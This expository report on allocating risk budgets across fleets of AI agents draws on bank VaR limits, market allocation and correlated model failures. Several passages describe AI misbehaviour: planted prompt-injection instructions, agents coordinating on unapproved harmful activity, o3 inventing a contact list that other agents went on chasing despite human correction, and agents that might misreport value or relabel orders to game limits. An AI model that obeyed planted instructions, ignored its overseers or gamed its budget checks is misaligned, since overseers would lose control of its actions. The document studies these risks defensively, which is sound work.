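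Dresel, Härtl and Johanning, in *Risk Capital Allocation using Value at Risk Limits*, estimated how much of its risk limit a cautious bank leaves unused. They simulated 20,000 days of trading by 30 traders, each dealing in one stock, under a total VaR limit of €3 million. The traders' individual limits ranged from about €108,000 to €316,000 and summed to €5.04 million. Because the stocks were not perfectly correlated, the traders' combined VaR would stay at €3 million even if all 30 bet in the same direction. Every trader always used their full limit, but together they used on average only 31% of the total limit, and at most 81%, because some bet on rises while others bet on falls. The paper cites a similar figure from a New York investment bank, whose twenty trading businesses together needed only 29.8% of the risk capital they would have needed separately.

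They then tried two ways to use the rest. In the first, each trader reported the direction of the day's bet to a central office, which scaled everyone's position so that the total came to exactly €3 million. Average daily profit tripled from about €180,000 to €545,000, but its standard deviation also tripled, and profit per euro of VaR used stayed at about 18%. In the second, a "treasurer" with no forecasting skill placed an extra bet each day with whatever the traders had left over. This doubled the profit but also increased risk. A bank might accept the extra risk, since it earns money by taking risk. The owner of the purchasing agents gains nothing from using up a budget for harm, so unused budget is a problem only if a limit has stopped a useful order.

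The danger from correlation also grows with the number of agents. If fifty agents have equal, uncorrelated risks and the company measures limits by standard deviation, a total limit of $250,000 allows each agent $250,000 ÷ √50, or about $35,000. That is seven times the equal share of $5,000. But if all fifty then lose their full limits at once, the company loses about $1.77 million.

Software can reduce this danger by checking the fleet's total as well as the agent's own cap before every action, which a daily limit report cannot do. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a fleet with the same figures as the purchasing company. A price alert reached every agent and made buying immediately look sensible. With only individual caps and rate limits, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, and by a factor of 48 with a thousand agents. With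 a shared ledger that also checked the total, the fleet never exceeded its tolerance, provided the charges were right. The caps can then safely add up to ten times the budget, because they only need to stop one agent from taking too much.

### Moving shares to where they are worth most

None of these rules depends on how much good an agent could do with a larger share. In *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), Ono and Williams proposed a way to take that into account for a single vehicle. Ayton and Levine (2016) introduce the method in a course guide with the same title, using the example of a racing car that must finish as fast as possible while keeping its chance of hitting a wall below a set figure.

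If every moment of the race gets an equal share of that chance, the car has to keep about the same safety margin everywhere. But driving close to the wall saves a lot of time on a corner and hardly any on a straight. The planner therefore starts with some division of the risk and finds the fastest route that respects it. It then takes some of the unused risk from moments that didn't need their whole share, gives it to moments where the margin is slowing the car down, and plans again. The shares still add up to the same total, so the union bound still holds. The route can't get slower, because the old route also satisfies the new limits.

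With several agents, a market can do the moving. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2010), Ono and Williams treat risk as a good with a price. A coordinator announces the price, each agent works out how much risk it would buy, and the coordinator raises the price if the agents want more than the budget and lowers it if they want less. Suppose three agents share a 0.3% chance of a serious incident, and each further 0.1% would save them this many hours of work:

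| Agent | First 0.1% | Second 0.1% | Third 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Equal shares save 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 hours. At a price of 5 hours per 0.1%, A and B each buy one unit and a third goes unsold. At 2.5 hours, A and B want two units each, which is more than the budget. At 3.5 hours, A buys two, B buys one and C buys none, and the fleet saves 20 hours. The coordinator doesn't need to see the table, only how much each agent would buy at the current price. The method works best when each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If an agent needs 0.2% before it can do anything, demand may jump from below the budget to above it, leaving no price at which the two match.

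Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, compared a market with a simpler scheme. Their agents found their way around a flat map and four simulated indoor scenes, where passing close to obstacles added to a shared total of risk. In the simpler scheme, surplus transfers, an agent that cannot find a route within its share gets the minimum it needs. The planner takes this from other agents that have more than their own minimum, in a fixed order, and abandons that line of search if they do not have enough to spare. In the market scheme, each agent chooses the route with the lowest value of

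length + price × risk

and the planner adjusts the price up to 20 times, keeping the best set of routes that fits the budget.

The tests used 1,500 problems with five or ten agents. Fixed equal shares solved none of the hard ten-agent problems at any budget, because some agents had to pass through risky areas and could not borrow budget from the others. The starting split hardly mattered as long as the planner could change it later. At the tightest budget, surplus transfers solved 74% of problems on the flat map and 76% indoors. The market did better there, and it also found shorter routes at medium and large budgets. In one indoor example, agents took 15 steps on average under the tightest budget and 10.5 when the budget was raised a quarter of the way towards the risk of the shortest routes.

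These results support moving shares, but the test conditions were favorable. The planner had every agent's options before any of them moved, and up to ten minutes to plan for ten agents. Neither scheme is guaranteed to find a workable split when one exists. The budget also covers only the risk predicted by a trained model, so if the model underestimates a hazard, the agents can stay within budget and still hit something.

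Prices have also worked for language models, though the budget was money rather than harm. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) had a model estimate how much each phase of a coding task would benefit from more spending, then searched for a single price that used up the budget. On half the money it would otherwise have spent, the system kept 94.4% of the quality, compared with 88.1% when a model divided the money directly.

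A market for risk depends on honest bids. Straßberger doubts that an internal market would work well among bank traders, who know more about their own portfolios than anyone else and would fight over the shares. The same doubt applies to agents, because an agent that exaggerates the value of its task or understates the risk gets a larger share. Parimi and Williams's agents could not do this because one planner calculated everything for them. A company that wants a market should likewise have software outside the agents estimate both value and risk.

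### No share until an agent asks to act

All of these methods set shares before anyone knows which agents will need them. That is wasteful when agents create other agents. A coding agent asked to repair a live service may start a dozen helpers to diagnose the fault and draft fixes, most of which it will throw away. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, which gives the helpers no share of the budget until one of them asks to do something irreversible, such as deploying a fix.

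Until then, each helper works in a sandbox, an environment whose outside controls make the harm impossible, such as a copy of the code with no network access. When a helper asks to act, a program outside the agents estimates an upper bound on the chance that the action causes a catastrophe, which the owner has defined in advance. If that chance fits within the remaining budget, the program deducts it and permits that one action. If not, it refuses the request or requires a narrower one. The deduction stays on the ledger once the helper has the power to act, and a second attempt needs a new deduction. A person's approval does not let a request bypass this check.

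Let δ be the total budget, such as a 1% chance of any catastrophe. Let aᵢ be the charge for the i-th permitted action and Hᵢ the event that this action causes a catastrophe. The guarantee has two conditions. Each aᵢ must be at least as large as the chance of Hᵢ, given everything known before the program permitted the action. And the charges must never add up to more than δ. Then the chance that any permitted action ever causes a catastrophe is at most δ. The proof takes four steps:

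1. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the first n actions causes a catastrophe is at most P(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ).
2. P(Hᵢ) is an average over all the histories that could lead up to action i. In each history the chance of Hᵢ is at most the charge, so P(Hᵢ) is at most the average charge.
3. The sum in step 1 is therefore at most the average of a₁ + … + aₙ. That total is no more than δ in any history, so its average is no more than δ either.
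4. None of this depends on n, so the bound still holds however many actions follow.

The guarantee holds even if the actions are not independent, and the agents may create any number of helpers in any pattern. It resembles the guarantee Chen proved for the Actuarial Action Interface, extended to a group of agents that grows as it works.

Waiting to charge the budget until the agent has chosen a draft also lets it compare more drafts. Wang simulated an agent that picks the best of several drafts, with a budget of 5% and a charge of 1%. If every draft is charged when it is created, the agent can create only five. If only the chosen draft is charged, the best number is fourteen, and the average net benefit is 5.75% higher. The simulation assumes that 1% remains the right charge no matter how many drafts the agent compares, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

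Suppose half of all possible actions are harmless and the other half each have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that rates every action at 0.1% is right on average. But suppose the parent agent can tell which actions are difficult and requests permission only for those, because the easy ones don't need real tools. If the difficult actions are also the dangerous ones, each permitted action has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe but counts as only 0.1% against the budget. A 1% budget then allows ten actions, with a combined chance of catastrophe of about 2%. For the purchasing company, the cheapest of twenty quotes may be cheap because the supplier is a fraud. A risk estimate based on all the quotes would then be too low for the one the agent picks.

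The charge must therefore reflect everything the agent knew when it chose. One approach is to measure how often actions went wrong among those that agents selected in the same way, rather than among all the actions they considered. Wang's theorem assumes correct charges and does not show how to obtain them. Correct charges could also become wrong again if the agent's habits change or an attacker learns what the monitor overlooks.

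### When authorised agents authorise others

An agent may also pass part of its budget to its helpers, but it must deduct that part from its own budget. If an agent with a 1% budget starts three helpers, each of which starts three more, and every one inherits the full 1%, the thirteen agents together hold 13%. Wang's rule is that what an agent uses, plus what it hands to its helpers, must not exceed what it had.

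Wang also models what happens without a fixed budget, when each authorised agent can authorise others. Suppose an authorised agent starts m helpers on average and a share s of them receives authority. Each authorised agent then authorises R = m × s others on average. Every authorised agent independently causes a catastrophe with probability p. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the family, assuming the number of helpers follows a Poisson distribution.

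| R | p = 0.5% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

Below R = 1, each family of authorised agents dies out. At R = 0.6, a family has 2.5 members on average, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 2.5 times p and falls in proportion to p. At R = 1, the overall chance falls only with the square root of p, so making each agent a hundred times safer makes the fleet about ten times safer. Above R = 1, some families never stop growing, and those will eventually produce a catastrophe however small p is. At R = 1.4, this happens to 51.1% of families. An agent can still start three helpers at a time and keep R below 1, provided that on average fewer than one in three receives authority.

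Real families of agents don't grow forever, and their failures may not be independent. A defect that all the agents share adds a risk that remains even if each agent is made individually safer. For this reason, Wang treats the model as a diagnostic. With a fixed budget, the 1% bound would hold even at R = 1.4, as long as the charges were right, because the family would run out of budget and stop. If each action uses 0.1 percentage points of a 1% budget, the expected charges fit only when R is at most 0.9.

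Early requests can also empty a shared pool before more valuable ones arrive. In Mohammadi's simulation, ordinary orders went through in full before the price alert, but had to wait for the next refill after the rush had used up the budget. The same problem applies within one task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a single safety budget for a whole workflow, in which each risky step leaves less for later ones.

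Wang proposes a market-like price for risk, so that the gate rejects actions whose value does not justify their charge. Mohammadi tests cruder remedies. When one group of agents misbehaved, an innocent group drawing on the same pool completed only 48% of its work. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised that to 89%. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut the amount that colluding attackers could move from $459,000 to $200,000. But at Mohammadi's standard charge of 52% of an order's value, the same limit would rule out any single order above about $24,000.

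### Matching the rule to the fleet

| Fleet | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Many similar agents with small, routine tasks and little loss history | Equal shares |
| A few large groups with long loss records | Limits that sum to more than the total, with a check on the total before each action; Euler contributions to decide which group to cut back |
| Agents whose tasks a planner can compare before they start | Surplus transfers or a market price |
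| Agents that draft a lot but seldom act, or that create other agents | A charge only when an agent asks to act |

Equal shares suit agents that answer routine customer queries and can each issue small refunds. They work poorly for the fifty purchasing agents, whose needs are uneven and hard to predict. A single pool of $250,000 is better for them, with an amount deducted for each order when an agent asks to place it. Nothing would be deducted for drafts, and the $50,000 cap on each agent could stay. The owner could also limit any one product group to $150,000, so that a rush to buy steel does not use up the money for packaging.

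A market is probably not worth building for them yet. It would require a trustworthy estimate of what each order is worth, and the company could get much of the benefit by having a person choose between large orders when the pool runs low. The company could add Euler contributions once it has a year or two of losses to calculate them from.

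## Allowing for agents that fail together

A single cause that spoils many orders at once can push the purchasing agents' losses past their shared $250,000 budget, unless the amount charged to the budget for each order covers that order's worst loss. Such a cause is called a common trigger: an event, input or defect that makes many agents act or fail in the same way at the same time. Banks have this problem when several traders hold the same bet, and there is good reason to expect it more often among agents.

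### What agents have in common

Two traders on one desk read the same news but often disagree about it. In the simulation by Dresel and colleagues, opposing bets kept 30 traders to an average of 31% of their total limit. Fifty purchasing agents, however, may be copies of one model with the same instructions, ordering tool and price feed. If the feed mistakenly lists the price of a kilogram of steel as the price of a tonne, all fifty will see steel at a thousandth of its real price.

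*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists a shared model among the main risk factors for an organisation that runs all its own agents. Copies of a model have the same blind spots, so an agent that receives another's mistake is less likely to correct it. Agents can also move together without making any mistake. In one of the report's examples, a seller cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and they all move to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

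An attacker can deliberately create a common trigger by planting instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that agents read, hoping the agents will obey them. Reid and colleagues cite a security assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found 506 such attempts in 72 hours. Sixty were duplicate posts from one source, addressed to any agent that read them. Copies of one model are more likely than different human traders to react alike to such a message. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) mentions the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

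Errors can also spread from one agent to another, which calls for different precautions. The Australian report describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies was not enough to stop the error. Separating the agents' files might have stopped it, but would not help if fifty agents each got the same wrong price directly from the same feed.

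### One hundred agents and a $100,000 loss

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in any week. The expected loss is $100,000 a week, however the failures are connected. If the agents fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them fail is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 100. Three or fewer fail in 98.2% of weeks, and four or fewer in 99.7%, so the 99% VaR is $400,000. The worst 1% of weeks is made up of 0.66 percentage points with four failures and 0.34 with five or more. The average over those weeks is 4.4 failures, which gives an expected shortfall of about $440,000.

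Now suppose the agents fail only through a common trigger, such as a faulty model update, which has a 1% chance of happening each week and makes all 100 fail. The company loses nothing in 99% of weeks, so its 99% VaR is zero, and under a VaR limit the fleet would appear to use none of its budget. In the remaining 1% of weeks the company loses $10 million, which is its expected shortfall.

A real fleet probably has both kinds of failure. In the mixed case, the trigger has a 0.1% chance of occurring each week. In weeks without it, each agent fails independently with a chance of about 0.9%, which keeps each agent's overall chance of failing at 1%. Trigger weeks make up a tenth of the worst 1% of weeks and add $1 million to the expected shortfall. The other nine-tenths add about $385,000. The table also includes a fleet of ten groups of ten agents. Each group has its own 1% trigger, and the groups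 fail independently of one another.

| | Independent | Mixed | Ten groups | One common trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 63.4% | 59.6% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 99% VaR | $400,000 | $400,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $440,000 | $1.39 million | $1.44 million | $10 million |
| Chance of losing $10 million | Practically zero | 0.1% | Practically zero | 1% |

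The mixed fleet is easy to mistake for the independent one. The two have the same VaR, and until the trigger occurred, the mixed fleet's loss records would look like those of 100 independent agents. The company would wait 1,000 weeks on average, or about 19 years, for the trigger to occur.

### Opposite corrections for two kinds of budget

When the agents share a common trigger instead of failing independently, the chance of any loss falls from 63.4% to 1%, but the expected shortfall rises from $440,000 to $10 million. Fewer weeks have losses, but each bad week is much worse. An owner therefore has to know whether the budget limits the frequency or the size of losses before correcting for correlation.

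A budget for the chance of any incident needs no extra margin, because the union bound is merely too cautious when agents fail together.

A budget for the total loss does need a margin, which can be very large. If the company wants an expected shortfall of at most $1 million, it can run about 390 of these agents when they fail independently, but only ten when one trigger makes them all fail. Splitting the fleet into groups makes this budget easier to meet but the other one harder to meet. With ten separate groups, the expected shortfall falls from $10 million to $1.44 million, but the share of weeks in which some group fails rises from 1% to 9.6%. The split is worthwhile if failures only lose money, but not if each one exposes a customer's medical record.

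Adding agents does not dilute the risk from a common trigger either. With 100 independent agents, the expected shortfall is $4,400 per agent, and with 10,000 it is about $1,300. In the mixed case it can never fall below $10,000 per agent, because every agent loses $100,000 in a tenth of the worst weeks. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove a general version of this result for agents that share a model. In their model, dividing a fleet into segments limits how far a failure spreads but does not lower the floor. To lower it, the organisation has to prevent the harmful action or end the dependence on one model. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper does not establish how high the floor is for any actual fleet.

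Charging every order at its worst loss avoids most of this difficulty, but the charge may contain a shared error. The $250,000 budget covers 17 signed contracts because each is charged $14,000, which assumes that the company could resell each $20,000 machine for $6,000. If that resale figure comes from one faulty price feed and the machines are worthless, the company loses $340,000 on the 17 contracts, even though each one passed the ledger's check.

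### How often different models make the same mistake

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that running agents on models from several companies does less to keep the agents from failing together than the number of models would imply.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models' answers to 12,032. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, whoever made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the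 same link with accuracy among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. A company that replaces its agents' models with more accurate ones should expect fewer errors, but a larger share of those that remain may coincide.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants independently.

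Another way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent models would be as informative as the ones tested. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. *SynthAVE* (2026) did the same for models that checked product data for online shops, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did so for 15 small models that estimated quantities.

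| Study | Correlation within a model or family | Correlation between different ones | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Not separated | 0.39 (all pairs) | 2.2 from 9 judges |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 (family) | 0.34 | 2.6 from 21 judges |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 | 1.65 from 30 estimates |

The correlation of 0.91 comes closest to the case of agents that are all copies of one model. At that correlation, 30 estimates from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. Using different models raises this only to 1.65.

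Two fleets with the same average correlation can also differ in how likely they are to lose everything. In the 100-agent example, the mixed fleet and the ten groups both have an average correlation of about 0.1 between agents, but only the mixed fleet has a realistic chance of losing all $10 million. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often every model fails. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair had predicted 2.3%. Although 17 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval, from 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

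Part of this overlap might come from the tests. A wrong answer key makes every model look wrong, and most models get hard questions wrong. The study of small models flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the average error shared between models by only 5.3%. In Kohli's main test, differences in difficulty explained less than a seventh of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

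### What a second model is worth

A company might use a second model to check orders rather than to place them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models accept something false. If each model accepts a share p of false claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

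p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Researchers tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. Suppose two checkers each approve 10% of bad orders. They both approve 4.2% of bad orders if the correlation is 0.36, and 3.3% if it is 0.26. Cutting each checker's error rate from 10% to 8% while the correlation stays at 0.36 also gives 3.3%. Using a different model for the second checker can therefore easily bring no benefit if that model is less accurate.

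Majority votes have a mixed record for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but the panel in *SynthAVE* beat all of its members. Choosing models for their measured differences rather than by brand seems to help. Tieman and Markou compared the text that 38 models wrote in reply to the same prompts, then picked groups of five whose text had the least structure in common. Under a majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

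Almost all of this evidence concerns answers to questions, not orders, payments or deletions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the closest evidence to agents' work, an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 programs to one specification. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs. It is therefore reasonable to assume some correlation between the failures of models in a fleet, but a figure measured on question answering should not be used as the figure for purchasing.

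As a rough example, suppose the company moves half of its 100 agents to a second model, and each model has a 1% chance per week of a fault that makes all its agents fail. If the faults are independent, the expected shortfall drops from $10 million to $5.05 million. If they have a correlation of 0.34, as the judges from different families did in *SynthAVE*, both models fail in 0.35% of weeks, and the expected shortfall is $6.73 million. The second model is still worth having if it is nearly as good as the first, but the owner should not assume it halves the risk.

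### Stress scenarios and sub-limits

Since the correlation is so uncertain, it is safer to limit the loss one trigger could cause, without estimating how likely that trigger is. Banks do this with stress limits. The owner of a fleet can list everything that more than one agent depends on, such as a model version, a set of instructions, a login, a price feed or a supplier. The owner then assumes that one item fails and every agent using it takes the worst action its permissions allow, and adds up the losses, including those from orders already outstanding.

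The scenario should also assume that any charge that depends on the failed item is wrong. The company with the faulty resale prices would then count each contract at $20,000 instead of $14,000, so it could sign 12 contracts within its $250,000 budget instead of 17. Besides losing those five contracts, the company would need staff time to keep the list up to date. A scenario protects only against failures that someone has thought of. Two suppliers may sell agents under different names that run on the same model, and the buyer may have no way of finding out.

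A concentration sub-limit turns the same list into a rule that software can apply. The company might keep its total at $250,000 but allow at most $100,000 of outstanding charges on orders placed by any one model, and at most $80,000 on orders that rely on any one price feed. Each order counts against the total and every sub-limit that applies to it. If a model update goes wrong, the company loses at most $100,000 through that model, provided the charges are right.

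Sub-limits by model can leave budget idle, since agents on one model may have to stop while another model's share goes unused. The company also has to test and maintain several models, and the weaker ones will make more mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest auditing which agents share a base model, training data or prompts before deciding what to diversify. This is sensible because a sub-limit by model protects against a fault in that model but not against an error that most models share. If three models all accept the same fake invoice, three sub-limits of $100,000 offer no more protection than the $250,000 total limit. A sub-limit on payments to any new supplier would offer more protection in that case.

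### Staggered action and charges for agreement

Staggering the agents' actions gives the company time to notice a problem before the whole fleet has acted. Suppose a trigger would make all 100 agents lose $100,000 each, but the company releases them in ten waves of ten, an hour apart. If someone notices the fault two and a half hours after the first wave and stops the remaining waves, only three have acted, and the loss is $3 million instead of $10 million. Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays between a decision and the resulting transaction for the same reason. They discuss these delays for markets that many organisations share, where everyone has to agree to the rule, but a company that owns the whole fleet can impose them itself.

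The saving depends on how soon someone notices the fault. If nobody discovers bad payments until the monthly accounts, hourly waves save nothing. An attacker who knows the schedule can plant an instruction that does no visible harm until all ten waves have read it. Delay also costs money when prices are moving, and it is dangerous when the action is an urgent security fix. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, but their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the harmful action. Staggering makes interception possible for every wave after the first, as long as the company can halt the waiting agents.

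The last remedy is to raise the charge when many agents propose the same thing. Suppose an order for steel normally carries a charge of $5,000, and each earlier steel order that day adds 10% of that amount. The charge is then $5,500 for the second order and $10,000 for the eleventh. This surcharge reduces the number of orders that a $250,000 budget covers from 50 to 23. In Mohammadi's simulated rush to buy after a price alert, a rule like this would have slowed the fleet well before it reached its total. The 10% is invented, and a company would have to tune it on its own records.

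The surcharge treats agreement as a warning sign, but agents often agree for good reasons. Fifty agents may all want to buy steel because it is cheap, and the surcharge would then make the company miss a bargain. Kohli's results suggest that unanimity is good evidence, though weaker than it would be if the judges were independent. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right in 99.99% of their unanimous answers.

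The software also needs a rule for which proposals count as the same. A rule that matches product codes will treat fifty orders for fifty kinds of steel as unrelated, while one that matches whole categories will penalise orders that have little in common. Agents that learn the rule may relabel or split their orders to avoid the surcharge. Reid and colleagues discuss a related control, automatic limits on the use of a shared resource, and advise hiding its trigger conditions from the agents. In a company's own fleet, the software can also read the product and supplier from the order itself, as the Actuarial Action Interface does with a tool's properties.

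## Leaving headroom and moving allowances between agents

The unused part of a limit or allowance is its headroom. Without headroom, a group of agents has to turn down even a good order, but too much headroom holds budget that other groups could use. After splitting the risk budget, the owner has to decide how much of each allowance should normally go unused, how often to change the allowances, and which groups should gain when they change. Banks offer evidence on all three decisions, because US regulators collect daily figures on large banks' trading desk limits and how much of each limit the desks use.

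### How much bank desks leave unused

Most desks stay far below their limits. Bräuning and colleagues found that the median of 1,114 desks used about 25% of its VaR limit, and only about one in ten typically used more than 48%. Li and colleagues, who studied 18 Treasury desks at ten banks from 2015 to early 2023, found average use of 30%.

Desk limits usually add up to more than the bank's total, so unused desk limits do not mean that banks waste three-quarters of their capacity for risk. Banks also report use at the end of the day, while desks make most of their income on positions they opened that day. Some desks probably come closer to their limits between reports.

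A desk needs headroom partly because its VaR can rise while it does nothing. If daily price swings double, the VaR of an unchanged portfolio roughly doubles too. Suppose the charges for what a group already holds could grow by a factor of k before anyone could react. To stay within an allowance of A, the group should normally use no more than

A ÷ k

A desk at 25% of its limit can therefore withstand a fourfold rise in volatility. For the purchasing agents, k depends on the kind of order. The $14,000 charge for a signed machine contract would rise to $20,000 if the machine had no resale value. That makes k about 1.4, so a group that signs such contracts could normally use 70% of its allowance. The $1,000 charge for a refundable order rises to $14,000 when the refund period ends, so k is 14. A group that places such orders should use only about 7% of its allowance, unless someone reliably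 confirms before the refund period ends that the company wants each machine.

Too little headroom can also do harm. *Dealer constraints and government bond markets* (Bräuning, Scheicher and Stein) estimates that a typical unexpected tightening of VaR limits (one standard deviation) lowers Treasury dealers' net positions and turnover by about 2.1% each. *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns* (Barbiero, Bräuning and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar shock to currency desks cut turnover by up to 3% and widened the gap between buying and selling prices by 6%. The effect on exchange rates faded after a quarter, which suggests that other banks took over the business. A company whose purchasing agents run out of headroom has no such substitute, so its orders wait.

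### Slowing down near the limit

Desks hold back well before they reach their limits. Li and colleagues estimate that when a Treasury desk's use of its limit doubles, its net position a week later is about 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been. A desk that expects Treasury prices to fall might sell anyway, so the researchers also used changes in the limits of the bank's other desks, which reflect the bank's appetite for risk rather than the Treasury desk's view of the market. This gave a larger effect of about 26%.

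When a desk's use of its limit doubles, its new trades over the next day also bring in about 7 cents more for each dollar of VaR, because the desk charges clients more or takes only the better trades.

In March 2020, as investors rushed to sell Treasuries at the start of the pandemic, the desks' average use of their limits rose to nearly 100%. On 13 March, use ranged from 15% at one desk to 108% at another. Banks raised some limits, but too late and by too little. On a given day that month, a desk had a 3% chance of getting a higher limit, compared with 0.3% over the whole study period. Desks with less headroom sold more to the Federal Reserve and bought less from clients, about 15% less for each doubling of limit use. *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making* (Anderson, McArthur and Wang, 2023) found the same problem at corporate bond desks, where banks loosened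 limits by less than the risk had grown.

The Federal Reserve's purchases restored headroom by taking bonds off the dealers' books. Dealers that sold more bonds to the Fed went on to buy more from their clients, including bonds the Fed was not buying. A fleet's owner can likewise restore headroom without raising any allowance, by cancelling refundable orders or confirming that the company wants the goods.

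Moving headroom from one bank to another would have helped less, because nearly all of them were in trouble at once. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, from Risk.net, reports that seven of the eight largest dealers had daily losses above their VaR a total of 42 times in the first three months of 2020. At the 99% level used in US capital rules, eight banks would expect about five breaches between them in a quarter.

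### How often limits change, and which desks gain

Outside a crisis, trading limits seldom change. Bräuning and colleagues found no change in 84.1% of desk-months (one desk observed for one month), an increase in 7.9% and a cut in 8.0%. On average, a desk's limit changes about twice a year. Li and colleagues argue that a limit must be hard to change to deter traders. US rules require banks to analyse the grounds for any increase and have someone independent review the analysis.

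When banks do change limits, they tend to shift them towards desks that earn more per dollar of VaR, which Bräuning and colleagues call "winner-picking". A desk with a higher limit can also earn more, so it is hard to show that higher earnings cause higher limits. The researchers therefore looked at what happened after other banks closed desks.

Suppose Bank A stops trading municipal bonds as part of a change in strategy. Some of its customers move to Bank B, whose municipal bond desk now earns more through no decision of its own. If Bank B then raises that desk's limit, the extra earnings are a plausible cause. For each bank and asset class, Bräuning and colleagues added up the limits of the desks that other banks had closed, as a share of all limits in that class. When this share rose by one standard deviation, the remaining banks' turnover in that class rose by about 5%. In the next period,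 their limits in that class rose by about 15%, and their limits in other classes fell by about 14%.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The drop in other classes was only 8% in a version that did not control for changes affecting a whole bank. The calculations also remove anything that all banks in an asset class experienced at the same time, which leaves largely a comparison between banks that closed a desk and banks that did not. Part of the 15% may therefore come from the closing banks' further cuts. Either way, banks move limits between asset classes within a roughly fixed total. Trading in the classes that lost limits fell by about a tenth.

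### Do AI agents adapt to a stated budget?

Li and colleagues' conversations with bank compliance staff suggest that traders face substantial fines for breaching a limit. An AI agent pays no fines, but it might still hold back if it knew how much of its budget was left. Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026 with budgets for tool calls, invented prices or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but not with budgets for harm.

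The most encouraging result comes from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave web-search agents a running count of their remaining searches and page visits, and advice on how to use them. Accuracy rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. With the counter and ten calls allowed per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as it had with a hundred calls and no counter, at 31% lower cost.

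But the counter did not make the agent spend less within a given budget. When allowed ten calls per tool, Gemini spent 6.8 cents a question with the counter and 5.2 cents without it. This is fine for a search budget, which is meant to be used up. Traders, however, leave part of their risk limit unused, and an agent that takes more risk because it sees room left is doing the opposite.

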